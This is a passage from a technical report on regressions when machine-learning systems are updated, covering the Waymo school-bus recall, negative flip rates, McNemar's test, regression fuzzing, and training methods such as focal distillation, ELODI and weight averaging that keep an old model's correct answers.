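Somebody then has to label the input with the output the network should have given. This may take seconds for a picture of a bus, but for a vehicle controller the reviewer has to decide what the vehicle should have done, which can depend on traffic law and on what other drivers did next. A wrong label is worse than none, because retraining would teach the network the error.

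Adding a failed case to the training data and retraining may correct that case but leave similar ones wrong. The correction extends only to inputs whose representations inside the network overlap with that of the corrected input, and two views that a person regards as the same situation may have representations that do not overlap at all.

For example, a driving model might score a scene as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and stop the car if the score is positive. Here x₁ is 1 when a bus's flashing lights are visible from the front, and x₂ is 1 when its stop arm is visible from the side. Both weights are −0.2, so the car does not stop for the bus from either direction. An engineer corrects the front view, (1, 0), with a step of 0.3, which raises w₁ to 0.1, and the car now stops. The side view, (0, 1), still scores −0.2 because x₂ was 0 in the corrected case, so the step did not change w₂.

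One image in a training set of 100,000 has very little influence on the average loss. Repeating it many times increases its influence, but may only teach the network to recognise that image.

The engineer then looks for related cases by searching stored recordings or by simulating the scene with different light, angles and traffic. Searching only for the nearest matches in the network's hidden layers would miss the side view for the same reason that training did, so it makes sense to search by description as well ("school bus, stop arm out"). Some of the cases found should be kept out of the training data to test whether the new network has learned the situation or just the examples.

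The new cases also enlarge the set of inputs on which the owner has to show that the system is safe. Cheng and Yan call the original set D_in and the addition Δ_in. The owner previously had to show that f(x) is a safe output for every x in D_in, and now has to show it for every x in D_in ∪ Δ_in. In the two-unit example, accepting one image with values (4.5, 2) widens the first range to [0, 4.5] and increases the area of the box of accepted values from 8 to 9. A formal proof would have to cover the whole added strip, including values such as (4.5, 1.1) and (4.5, 2.9), about which the engineer has no data.

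Widening the range without doing the rest of this work would only turn off the alarm. After retraining, the engineer also has to record all the ranges again, because the same images produce different values once the weights have changed.

Under the framework proposed for aviation, findings from operation could lead developers to revisit earlier decisions, including the architecture of the AI component. It is less clear how a regulator should treat the resulting new version. The company Daedalean studied visual landing guidance and traffic detection in a joint project with EASA. The second of the project's two reports examined out-of-distribution detection, but both reports left changes after certification for later work.

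### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the reported incident, a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

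Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the regulator, NHTSA. The cars' software already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

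On this account, the failure was a regression as much as a coverage gap. Waymo says that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the features that avoid blocking other vehicles were older. A change to prediction had altered how a later stage of the system handled encounters with school buses, which presumably nobody intended. Since the release went out, the tests beforehand either did not include such encounters or failed to expose the change. School buses were a familiar part of the cars' surroundings, so it is hard to regard the failure as use outside the domain. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asks whether the car was inside the domain in each incident.

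The recall report does not identify a learned component as the cause. Its field for the cause is blank, and the only component it lists is the driving software as a whole. Such systems often use a neural network for prediction, but the report does not specify whether this method was one, or whether the change involved new training data, new weights or ordinary code. The case is therefore good evidence about updates to a system that may contain learned parts, but we can learn little from it about gaps in a network's training data.

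Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing buses, and found the fault. The pattern was visible in the outcomes, so they did not need a monitor to flag individual inputs as unusual. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. It also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so outsiders cannot easily tell which change had what effect.

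Waymo decided on the recall in December, and it covered 3,067 vehicles. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions from it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is correct, an average over all driving is very weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, and Peña himself acknowledged that this behaviour should be better.

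The passes continued after the update. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from Austin's school district (Austin ISD), reports 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those five cars may not yet have received the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, which would have narrowed the operating domain by time of day. Blad reports that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, but some of those may have happened before the August release, so it may not explain all of them.

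At least one of the later passes happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking if this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

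In that incident, the system asked a remote assistant for help and received a wrong answer. If Waymo had used that answer as a training label, it would have taught a network that a bus with flashing lights and extended arms was inactive. Better training might make such questions rarer, but the remote-assistance procedure seems to need attention too. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

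The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. But the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

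## Counting the errors that an update introduces

Waymo's engineers traced the fault in the August release only after cars had driven past stopped school buses. An engineer can find a regression before release by running the old and new versions on a regression set, which is a fixed collection of labelled inputs, and comparing their answers one by one. Comparing only average accuracy is not enough, because many answers can change while the average barely moves.

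### Four outcomes for each input

An input is a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong. The reverse is a positive flip. Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate in 2020 as a measure of regression. It is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test inputs.

Suppose the old version classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly and the new version 9,200, with 600 positive flips and 400 negative ones:

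| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 400/10,000, or 4%. To relate it to accuracy, let n be the number of negative flips, p the number of positive flips and b the number of inputs that both versions get wrong. The old version makes p + b errors and the new one makes n + b, so

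new errors − old errors = (n + b) − (p + b) = n − p.

In the example, new errors minus old errors (800 − 1,000) and negative flips minus positive flips (400 − 600) both equal −200. Dividing by the number of inputs turns the counts into rates, so the new error rate minus the old one equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. An owner who hears that accuracy rose from 90% to 92% can work out that there were 200 more positive flips than negative ones, but there could have been 200 positive flips and no negative ones, or 1,000 positive and 800 negative.

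Those two cases are the extremes. If e_old and e_new are the two error rates, then

max(0, e_new − e_old) ≤ negative flip rate ≤ min(1 − e_old, e_new).

The lower limit is above zero only when accuracy has fallen. If the new version is three percentage points less accurate, at least 3% of inputs must be negative flips. The upper limit holds because every negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so there can't be more negative flips than correct answers from the old version or errors from the new one. In the example, the rate can range from 0 to 8%.

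If the two versions made their errors independently, the new one would fail on 8% of the images that the old one got right, and the negative flip rate would be 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2%. Yan and colleagues divide the measured rate by this estimate to get a relative rate, which makes it easier to compare datasets with different error rates. Here it is 4/7.2, or about 56%. In their experiments the relative rate was always below 100%. They attribute this to both versions having learned from the same data.

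### Backward compatibility and user trust

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software that relies on the system still works afterwards. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to classifiers in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Their compatibility score is the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 8,600/9,000, or 95.6%.

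The remaining 4.4% are the same 400 negative flips, divided by the 9,000 inputs the old version got right instead of all 10,000. Researchers use both denominators, so readers need to check which one a paper uses before comparing its figures. The gap between the two rates is small when the old version was accurate but grows as its accuracy falls. If the old version was right on only half the inputs, a negative flip rate of 4% means the update broke 8% of the previously correct answers.

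Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, use the same compatibility score but point out that it is high when the new version is nearly perfect, even if all of that version's errors are new. Suppose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% on 10,000 inputs, and the old version was right about all 50 inputs that the new one gets wrong. The compatibility score is still 99.5%. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which would be zero here. In the earlier example it is 400/800, so half of the new version's errors are new.

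New errors can do more harm than old ones because people may already have learned to work around the old ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers, who played a game of judging whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the game compute the true answer, but then they earned nothing for that object.

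The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of object it got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced errors on kinds of object that the assistant used to get right, they did worse than workers whose assistant had not changed.

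A worker who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts the 80% of answers that are right and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects for which the worker trusts the assistant. The worker still accepts the answers for these objects, but they are now right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%. Average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, even though the assistant has improved.

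In the experiment, performance stabilised again as workers learned the new pattern. The game was artificial, because the researchers assigned the right answers at random so that nobody could become an expert. A doctor who can recognise an implausible recommendation might lose less from such an update.

The harm from an update also depends on which answers people rely on. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it stays right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. A negative flip does no damage if the user always checks that kind of answer. But a developer with many users usually can't track what each one trusts, which is a reason to count all negative flips.

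Software can also depend on a model's old behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that scans receipts with a text-recognition model and compares the company names with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. If a more accurate model starts reading the zeros as letters, the fake name becomes "Google llc." and the fraudulent receipt passes. Yan and colleagues think owners seldom update deployed classifiers because of the risk of such breakages, despite the steady improvements researchers report.

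### How many answers real updates break

Retraining can turn correct answers into wrong ones even when the data and design stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models (logistic regression) on the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The first and second models both averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second model got only 94.5% of the first one's correct cases right. The first model had also made 78.3% of the second one's errors, so about a fifth of the second model's errors were new. The 94.5% score implies a negative flip rate of 3.9%, while the 78.3% score implies 6.4%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

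Large image classifiers behave similarly. The two equally accurate ResNet-152 copies differed on 10.4% of images. If exactly one copy was right on each of these images, half of them were negative flips, which gives the 5.2% that Yan and colleagues estimate. They also trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice and measured a negative flip rate of 6.44%.

The table compares new random seeds with larger changes. None of the updates used special training to reduce flips. The measurements for new seeds and architectures come from Yan and colleagues, those for added classes from *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, and those for added text from *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. The positive flip rates follow from the identity, and the relative rate is the measured negative flip rate divided by the estimate for independent errors.

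| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, ImageNet photographs | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 30% |
| New seed, iNaturalist photographs | 40.69% | 41.06% | 7.77% | 7.40% | 32% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 27% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% | 25% |
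| Added classes, ImageNet | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% | 6.30% | 43% |
| Added classes, CIFAR-100 | 33.27% | 40.40% | 14.04% | 6.91% | 52% |
| Added text, voice-assistant requests | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 24% |
| Added text, banking questions | 17.2% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Added text, news articles | 15.0% | 12.0% | 3.4% | 6.4% | 33% |

Retraining ResNet-18 with a new seed caused more negative flips than replacing it with a better network. An owner who retrains from scratch and measures a negative flip rate of 5% therefore can't assume that the intended change caused it. To judge how much of it chance could explain, they could retrain the old version with another seed and count the negative flips from that alone. Negative flips can occur even when both models start from the same pre-trained weights, as the two iNaturalist models did. A large improvement can also introduce them.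 When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet with the much newer ResNet-152, error fell considerably, but 3% of the images were negative flips.

The highest rates come from updates that added classes. In these 2025 measurements, the researchers counted errors only on the original classes, so the new classes did not add harder images to the test. But the new version had more labels to choose from, and the added classes left less room between the old ones. On CIFAR-100, the new version introduced about twice as many errors as it corrected.

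Some earlier measurements look much worse, though the reason is less clear. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions kept 40% to 76% of the answers that the old versions got right. The lowest figure was for a logistic-regression model of hospital deaths. If its old version was right about 70% of patients, losing 60% of those correct answers would introduce errors for 42% of all patients, which is hard to reconcile with an improvement.

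The researchers measured the improvement by the area under the ROC curve, which rose from 0.68 to 0.77. The area is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas whether an answer is correct also depends on the cut-off. The scores may have shifted relative to the cut-off between versions. If so, adjusting the cut-off could restore many of the correct answers that were lost.

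Adding training data can raise the negative flip rate even as accuracy improves. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, enlarged a training set in rounds and compared each model with the one before. Accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on CIFAR-100. When they varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes, the rate fell with 5 or 20 classes and rose with 50 or 100. They suspect that with more classes, and so fewer examples of each, every new batch shifts the decision boundary more. The rate also rose when some classes were scarce in the training set but common in the test set.

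The quality of the added data matters too. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on large datasets containing errors often reduced compatibility significantly, even as accuracy rose. The answers that changed from right to wrong tended to fall where the errors in the data were concentrated.

### What a sample can establish

A regression set is a sample, so part of any difference between two versions may be due to chance. An engineer can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, to check whether accuracy has changed by more than chance would explain. The test uses only the flips, because on every other input the versions are both right or both wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Out of 1,000 flips, about 500 would then be positive, with a standard deviation of about 16, whereas the example has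 600.

The usual formula is

(p − n)² / (p + n) = (600 − 400)² / 1,000 = 40.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 40 less than once in a billion times. The new version is therefore almost certainly more accurate on inputs of this kind.

McNemar's test checks whether two versions differ in accuracy, but it does not measure how many regressions an update introduces. Its statistic is the squared difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, divided by their sum. An update with 600 positive and 400 negative flips gives 200²/1,000 = 40, and so does one with 40 positive flips and no negative ones. The retrained ResNet-18 had about 3,220 negative and 3,195 positive flips among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which gives about 0.1. The test detects no difference in accuracy, although the new version got more than 3,000 previously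 correct images wrong. An engineer who cares about regressions should therefore also estimate the negative flip rate directly. For 400 negative flips among 10,000 randomly sampled inputs, the 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%.

Even a test that finds no negative flips leaves some uncertainty about their rate. If the update breaks a proportion r of previously correct inputs, the chance of seeing no flips among m independent ones is (1 − r)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on r of about 3/m. With 3,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1%, so a system that handles a million previously correct inputs a day could still make up to 1,000 new errors daily. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 inputs without a flip.

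These inputs must also be independent and resemble those the system will receive. If the 3,000 images are frames from 30 short videos, the system will probably get the frames in each video right or wrong together. Counting each video as one observation raises the limit to about 9.5%. Grouping related images helps avoid treating them as independent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that teaches an image-and-text model to decline unanswerable questions. It uses held-out clusters of images, rather than separate images, to limit how many correct answers the model loses by declining.

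### Severity, subgroups and faulty labels

The negative flip rate counts every broken answer equally, whether the new version mistakes a van for a truck or misses a pedestrian. An owner can instead give each kind of error a weight and add up the weighted errors. Suppose candidate A has 400 negative flips, of which 10 are missed pedestrians and 390 confuse vans with trucks. Candidate B has 800, all between vans and trucks. If a missed pedestrian has 1,000 times the weight of a van-truck error, A's total is 10,390 and B's is 800, so B looks better. If it has only 10 times the weight, A's total drops to 490 while B's stays at 800, so A looks better.

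The ranking changes at a penalty of 41, so owners who set the penalty after seeing the results can get the ranking they want. They should set it beforehand, or set a separate limit on missed pedestrians so that no number of corrected errors on vans can offset them.

The negative flip rate can also be low overall but high for one group. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a prediction system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes errors on elderly patients. For example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients might be elderly, with the old version right about all of them and all 200 of the new version's errors among them. The negative flip rate would then be 2% overall and 20% among the elderly.

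Testing each group separately would reveal this, but small groups give weak evidence. If no predictions flip among 60 patients the old model got right, the true flip rate could still be about 5%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the update has affected none of the groups.

Wrong labels in the regression set can make a correction count as a negative flip. If someone has labelled a picture of a wolf as a dog, an old version that answered "dog" counts as right and a new version that answers "wolf" counts as wrong. Suppose 40 of 400 measured flips, or 10%, are of this kind. If better training removes all but 50 of the 360 real flips, the same 40 make up 44% of the remaining 90. If the owner then insisted on zero flips, the engineers would have to preserve the old version's mistakes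 in those 40 cases.

Rechecking the labels of only the negative flips makes the update look better than it is. Some positive flips have wrong labels too, and correcting those would turn apparent improvements into losses. Reviewers should check both kinds of flip, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer.

Using the same regression set repeatedly also makes results look too good. Suppose engineers train 20 candidates that all have a true negative flip rate of 4%, and test each on 1,000 inputs. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and if the variation is independent, the lowest of the 20 will typically be near 2.8%. That candidate is no better than the others, so reporting 2.8% would understate its true rate. Engineers who examine the flips and retrain until the flips disappear create a stronger bias, because they gradually fit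 the model to the regression set. Testing only the final candidate on a second set avoids both problems, at least until engineers reuse that set for the next release.

### Searching beyond the stored inputs

Engineers can extend the comparison to recordings from service without labelling most of them. A negative flip requires the two versions to give different answers, so an engineer can run both on 10,000 new recordings and find every flip by labelling only those on which they disagree, perhaps 1,100. Benkert and colleagues use such changes to select training examples, and treat each change as either a positive or a negative flip. With more than two classes, a change can be neither, because the two versions can give different wrong answers. The share of changed answers is therefore an upper limit on the negative flip rate, and an engineer can calculate it without labels.

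Predicting which inputs will flip has proved difficult. Yan and colleagues found that model uncertainty was relatively high for negative flips on ImageNet, but did not clearly separate them from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals for language models, such as a model's confidence and how far its outputs moved between versions, and found none that predicts regressions universally.

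In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs to make it fail. A regression fuzzer runs both versions of a network on altered inputs to find flips, which are inputs that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. In *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, Li, Fan and Liu (2025) argue for testing more than average performance because users may abandon a product if an improved version makes errors that the old one did not.

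The fuzzer starts from a stored input that both versions classify correctly. It makes a small change that should not affect the right answer, such as dimming or slightly rotating an image, and runs both versions again. If only the new version is now wrong, the fuzzer has found a negative flip. If both versions are still right but the new one is closer to an error, the fuzzer keeps the altered input and changes it further. An ordinary adversarial attack on the new version would not reliably find negative flips, because the altered input might cause the old version to fail as well.

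The two-weight network from the earlier example illustrates the search. The old version answers "yes" when 0.5x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the update changed this score to 0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂. The stored input (0.5, 1) has the right answer "no", and the two versions give it scores of −0.75 and −0.3, so both are right. The fuzzer lowers x₂ in steps of 0.1. After four steps the scores are −0.35 and −0.02. After the fifth, at (0.5, 0.5), they are −0.25 and 0.05, so the new version answers "yes" and the search has found a regression that the stored input did not reveal.

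The fuzzer found a fault only if the right answer at (0.5, 0.5) is still "no". The engineer made the update because the right answer at (1, 1) was "yes", and (0.5, 0.5) has the same proportions, so its right answer may also be "yes". In that case, the fuzzer has reported a correction as a fault. The same can happen with images, where enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. A fuzzer can limit the size of the changes or use a generative network to discard unrealistic images, but somebody should still check a sample of the results.

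A fuzzer also needs a way to favour different faults, or it may return thousands of slight variations on one flip. For example, it can favour inputs that produce a new combination of right and wrong labels. The number of flips found still depends on the starting inputs, the changes the fuzzer may make to them and the computing time, so it doesn't estimate how often the new version will fail in service. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that there are no flips.

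Engineers can add confirmed flips to the regression set for later releases, but should count them separately from randomly sampled inputs. Adding 500 of them to the 10,000 images in the first example would raise the measured negative flip rate from 4% to 8.6% without any change to the model.

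## Training the new model to keep the old model's correct answers

Besides counting negative flips, engineers can train the new model to produce fewer of them. The obvious way is to keep it close to the old model, but a new model kept too close will also repeat the old model's mistakes. The methods differ mainly in what they keep close and which model they keep it close to.

### From a limit to a penalty

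Xie and colleagues start from the problem an owner would ideally solve:

minimise Σ L(x) over the training set, subject to R = 0,

where L is the new model's ordinary training loss and R is its negative flip rate on a regression set. A limit of zero is hard to meet during training, so they loosen it to R ≤ C, where C might be 1%.

Training can't use even this looser limit directly. A tiny change in the weights usually flips no answers at all, so the flip rate gives training no direction to move in. Xie and colleagues therefore replace R with a smooth substitute S, such as the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities, and move the limit into the loss:

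minimise Σ L(x) + μ(S − C).

μ sets how strongly the penalty counts in training. If μ is fixed, the limit C has no effect, because subtracting a constant does not change which model weights give the smallest total. A limit of 1% therefore gives the same model as a limit of 5%. To enforce the limit, engineers would have to train, count the flips and repeat with a larger μ until the count was low enough, and the limit would then hold only for the inputs they counted.

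Xie and colleagues tested the penalty on seven language tasks, replacing a fine-tuned BERT with one fine-tuned from a different random seed. On average, the penalty reduced negative flips from 4.31% to 2.99% and raised accuracy from 84.08% to 85.81%. But on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, negative flips rose from 3.56% to 4.32%. The penalised models were trained for somewhat longer, which may explain part of the average gain in accuracy.

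Engineers can limit how many correct answers an update loses if the update can change answers in only one way. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a filter that can replace an answer with "none of the above". The filter scores how answerable each question looks, and the engineer sets the strictest threshold that keeps the loss of correct answers on held-out data within a chosen limit. With a limit of zero, the filter lost no correct answers on 5,626 answerable test questions, and correct abstention on unanswerable ones rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. With a limit of 0.5%, it lost 8 correct answers, compared with 298 at its default threshold, and correct abstention reached 74.1%.

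The zero setting also guarantees that the chance of losing any correct answer in a new group of related images is at most 1 in 184, if that group is statistically like the 183 groups used to set the threshold. But the filter can never turn a wrong answer to an answerable question into a right one, so it suits only updates that teach a model when to decline.

### Focal distillation

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Yan and colleagues adapted it to updates by making closeness to the old model matter more where the old model was right. Their method, focal distillation, minimises

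Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + Σᵢ (α + βcᵢ) · ½‖z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)‖²,

where z is a model's list of class scores before softmax, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model classifies training input xᵢ correctly and 0 if it does not. Every input has weight α, and inputs that the old model got right have weight α + β. Setting β to zero gives plain distillation.

Suppose the old model gives two images the same scores, 1.6 for "car" and 1.0 for "truck". The first image shows a car and the second a truck, so the old model is right only about the first. If a new model swaps the two scores for each image, the distance term is ½(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.36 per image. Plain distillation with α = 1 adds 0.36 to the loss for both the new error on the first image and the correction on the second. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new error adds 2.16 and the correction still adds 0.36.

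An engineer could try to prevent the new error with plain distillation at a weight of 6 on every image. But for the truck, the scores that minimise the total loss would then be about 1.50 for "car" and 1.10 for "truck", so the new model would copy the old mistake. With a weight of 1 they are about 1.17 and 1.43, and the answer becomes "truck". (This treats the image's scores as free to move on their own, which they are not in a real network.)

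Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet and varied the two weights for the second version. The first version's error was 30.24%. The positive flips in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| α | β | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
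| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

The best setting removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips with a very small rise in error. It also removed two-thirds of the positive flips, so the new model kept many more of the old model's mistakes. The extra weight favours correct answers, but all the images share the same network, so constraining it on most of them seems to constrain it on the rest.

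That did little harm here because the second version was not an improvement. When the new network was the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised error from 25.85% to 26.32%. Positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.82%, so the update corrected about a quarter fewer of the old network's errors.

A simpler method doubles the ordinary loss on images that the old model got right. In the ResNet-50 update, this lowered error to 24.41% and negative flips to 3.78%. But when Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on iNaturalist, the method raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%. None of these penalties compares the models on altered images, so they do not limit flips under attack.

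### Averaging several networks

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, for example by averaging their class scores. Yan and colleagues found that replacing one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks with another produced negative flips on only 1.70% of ImageNet images, even though the second ensemble had not been trained to resemble the first.

*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the variation between training runs. Suppose the right class for some image leads the runner-up by 1.0 on average across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the leads follow a bell curve, about 16% of single networks get the image wrong, and switching from one network to another causes a negative flip about 13% of the time. If the old and new models are each an average of eight networks, the standard deviation falls to 1/√8, or about 0.35, and the chance of a negative flip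 falls to about 0.2%. If the average lead is negative, both ensembles will usually be wrong, so there is no flip. With two different architectures the average leads differ too, so some flips remain however large the ensembles are. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 and found that the variation between them matched the theory well.

Running eight networks for every input costs about eight times as much as running one. ELODI moves this cost into training:

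1. The engineer trains eight copies of the new architecture from different random seeds.
2. For each training image, the program averages the copies' class scores.
3. It trains one more network on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for departing from these averages in the ten highest-scoring classes.
4. The owner deploys that network and discards the eight copies.

In an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ordinary training gave 24.66% error and 4.30% negative flips. ELODI reduced these to 23.10% and 2.11%, close to the 22.44% and 1.95% of full ensembles. ELODI also cut negative flips between two versions of BERT that sort news articles, from 0.93% to 0.29%, with almost no change in error.

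These results are for an old model that was also trained with ELODI, which an owner adopting the method for the first time will not have. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the old model, negative flips were about 3%, and adding a penalty for departing from the old model's scores reduced them to about 2.5%. The first ELODI update therefore gains less than later ones, and each update requires at least nine training runs.

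### Averaging old and new weights

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* deals with the more routine case in which the architecture stays the same and the owner has more labelled data. The engineer fine-tunes the old model on the old and new data together, then averages the weights before and after:

θ = tθ_old + (1 − t)θ_new.

Setting t = 0 gives the new model and t = 1 gives the old one. The engineer tests values in between on held-out data and picks one that keeps the new model's accuracy with fewer flips.

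Averaging works best on flips that only just crossed the decision boundary, as the two-weight model from the start of the report shows. Its weights were (0.5, −1) before the update and (0.8, −0.7) after, which corrected (1, 1) to "yes" but broke (1, 0.6), where the right answer is "no". Suppose the update also broke (1, 1.1), another "no", by giving it a score of 0.03. At t = 0.1 that score falls to −0.033, which restores the right answer, and (1, 1) stays correct with a score of 0.04. Restoring (1, 0.6) would require a t of about 0.8, but the correction to (1, 1) is lost once t reaches 1/6.

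The researchers tested the method with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on small training sets of 300 to 1,500 texts. Each cell shows accuracy followed by negative flips.

| Update | Retrained from the pre-trained model | Fine-tuned from the old model | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, voice-assistant requests | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
| More examples, banking questions | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
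| More examples, news articles | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |
| New classes, voice-assistant requests | 83.9%, 3.2% | 83.8%, 2.4% | 83.2%, 1.4% |
| New classes, banking questions | 86.5%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.8% | 86.0%, 1.0% |
| New classes, news articles | 87.9%, 3.5% | 87.9%, 4.2% | 87.6%, 3.6% |

Starting from the old weights reduced flips in five of the six updates, even without averaging. Averaging reduced them further, except in the update that added a class to the news-article data, where it did no better than plain retraining. Distillation from the old model did about as well as averaging in some tests, but changing its strength requires a new training run. An engineer can change t in moments, for instance if users complain after a release. Averaging several fine-tuned versions with the old model reduced flips further. With 16 fine-tuned versions, the flip rate in the update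 that added examples of voice-assistant requests fell to 0.7%, at 83.5% accuracy.

The method depends on both sets of weights lying in the same region of low loss. The model that the researchers retrained from the pre-trained weights was three times as far from the old one, and averages of the two had high loss and low accuracy. An owner who has retrained from scratch or changed the architecture therefore can't simply average the old and new weights.

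Such an owner can still run the old and new models together and average their output probabilities. This doubles the computation for every input, which the researchers consider impractical for many real-time systems. In their tests, averaging outputs did about as well as averaging weights when the update added examples, and slightly better when it added classes. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) deals with outputs made of several linked parts, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. It proposes using the old model to re-rank the new model's candidate outputs, which also requires keeping the old model in service. Doubling the computation per input seems reasonable for a system that handles a few thousand important cases a day, but much less so for a voice assistant.

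### Protecting old classes when adding new ones

To reduce the flips that added classes cause, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* adds a constant k to the score of every new class during training, before computing the loss, and omits k when the model is in service.

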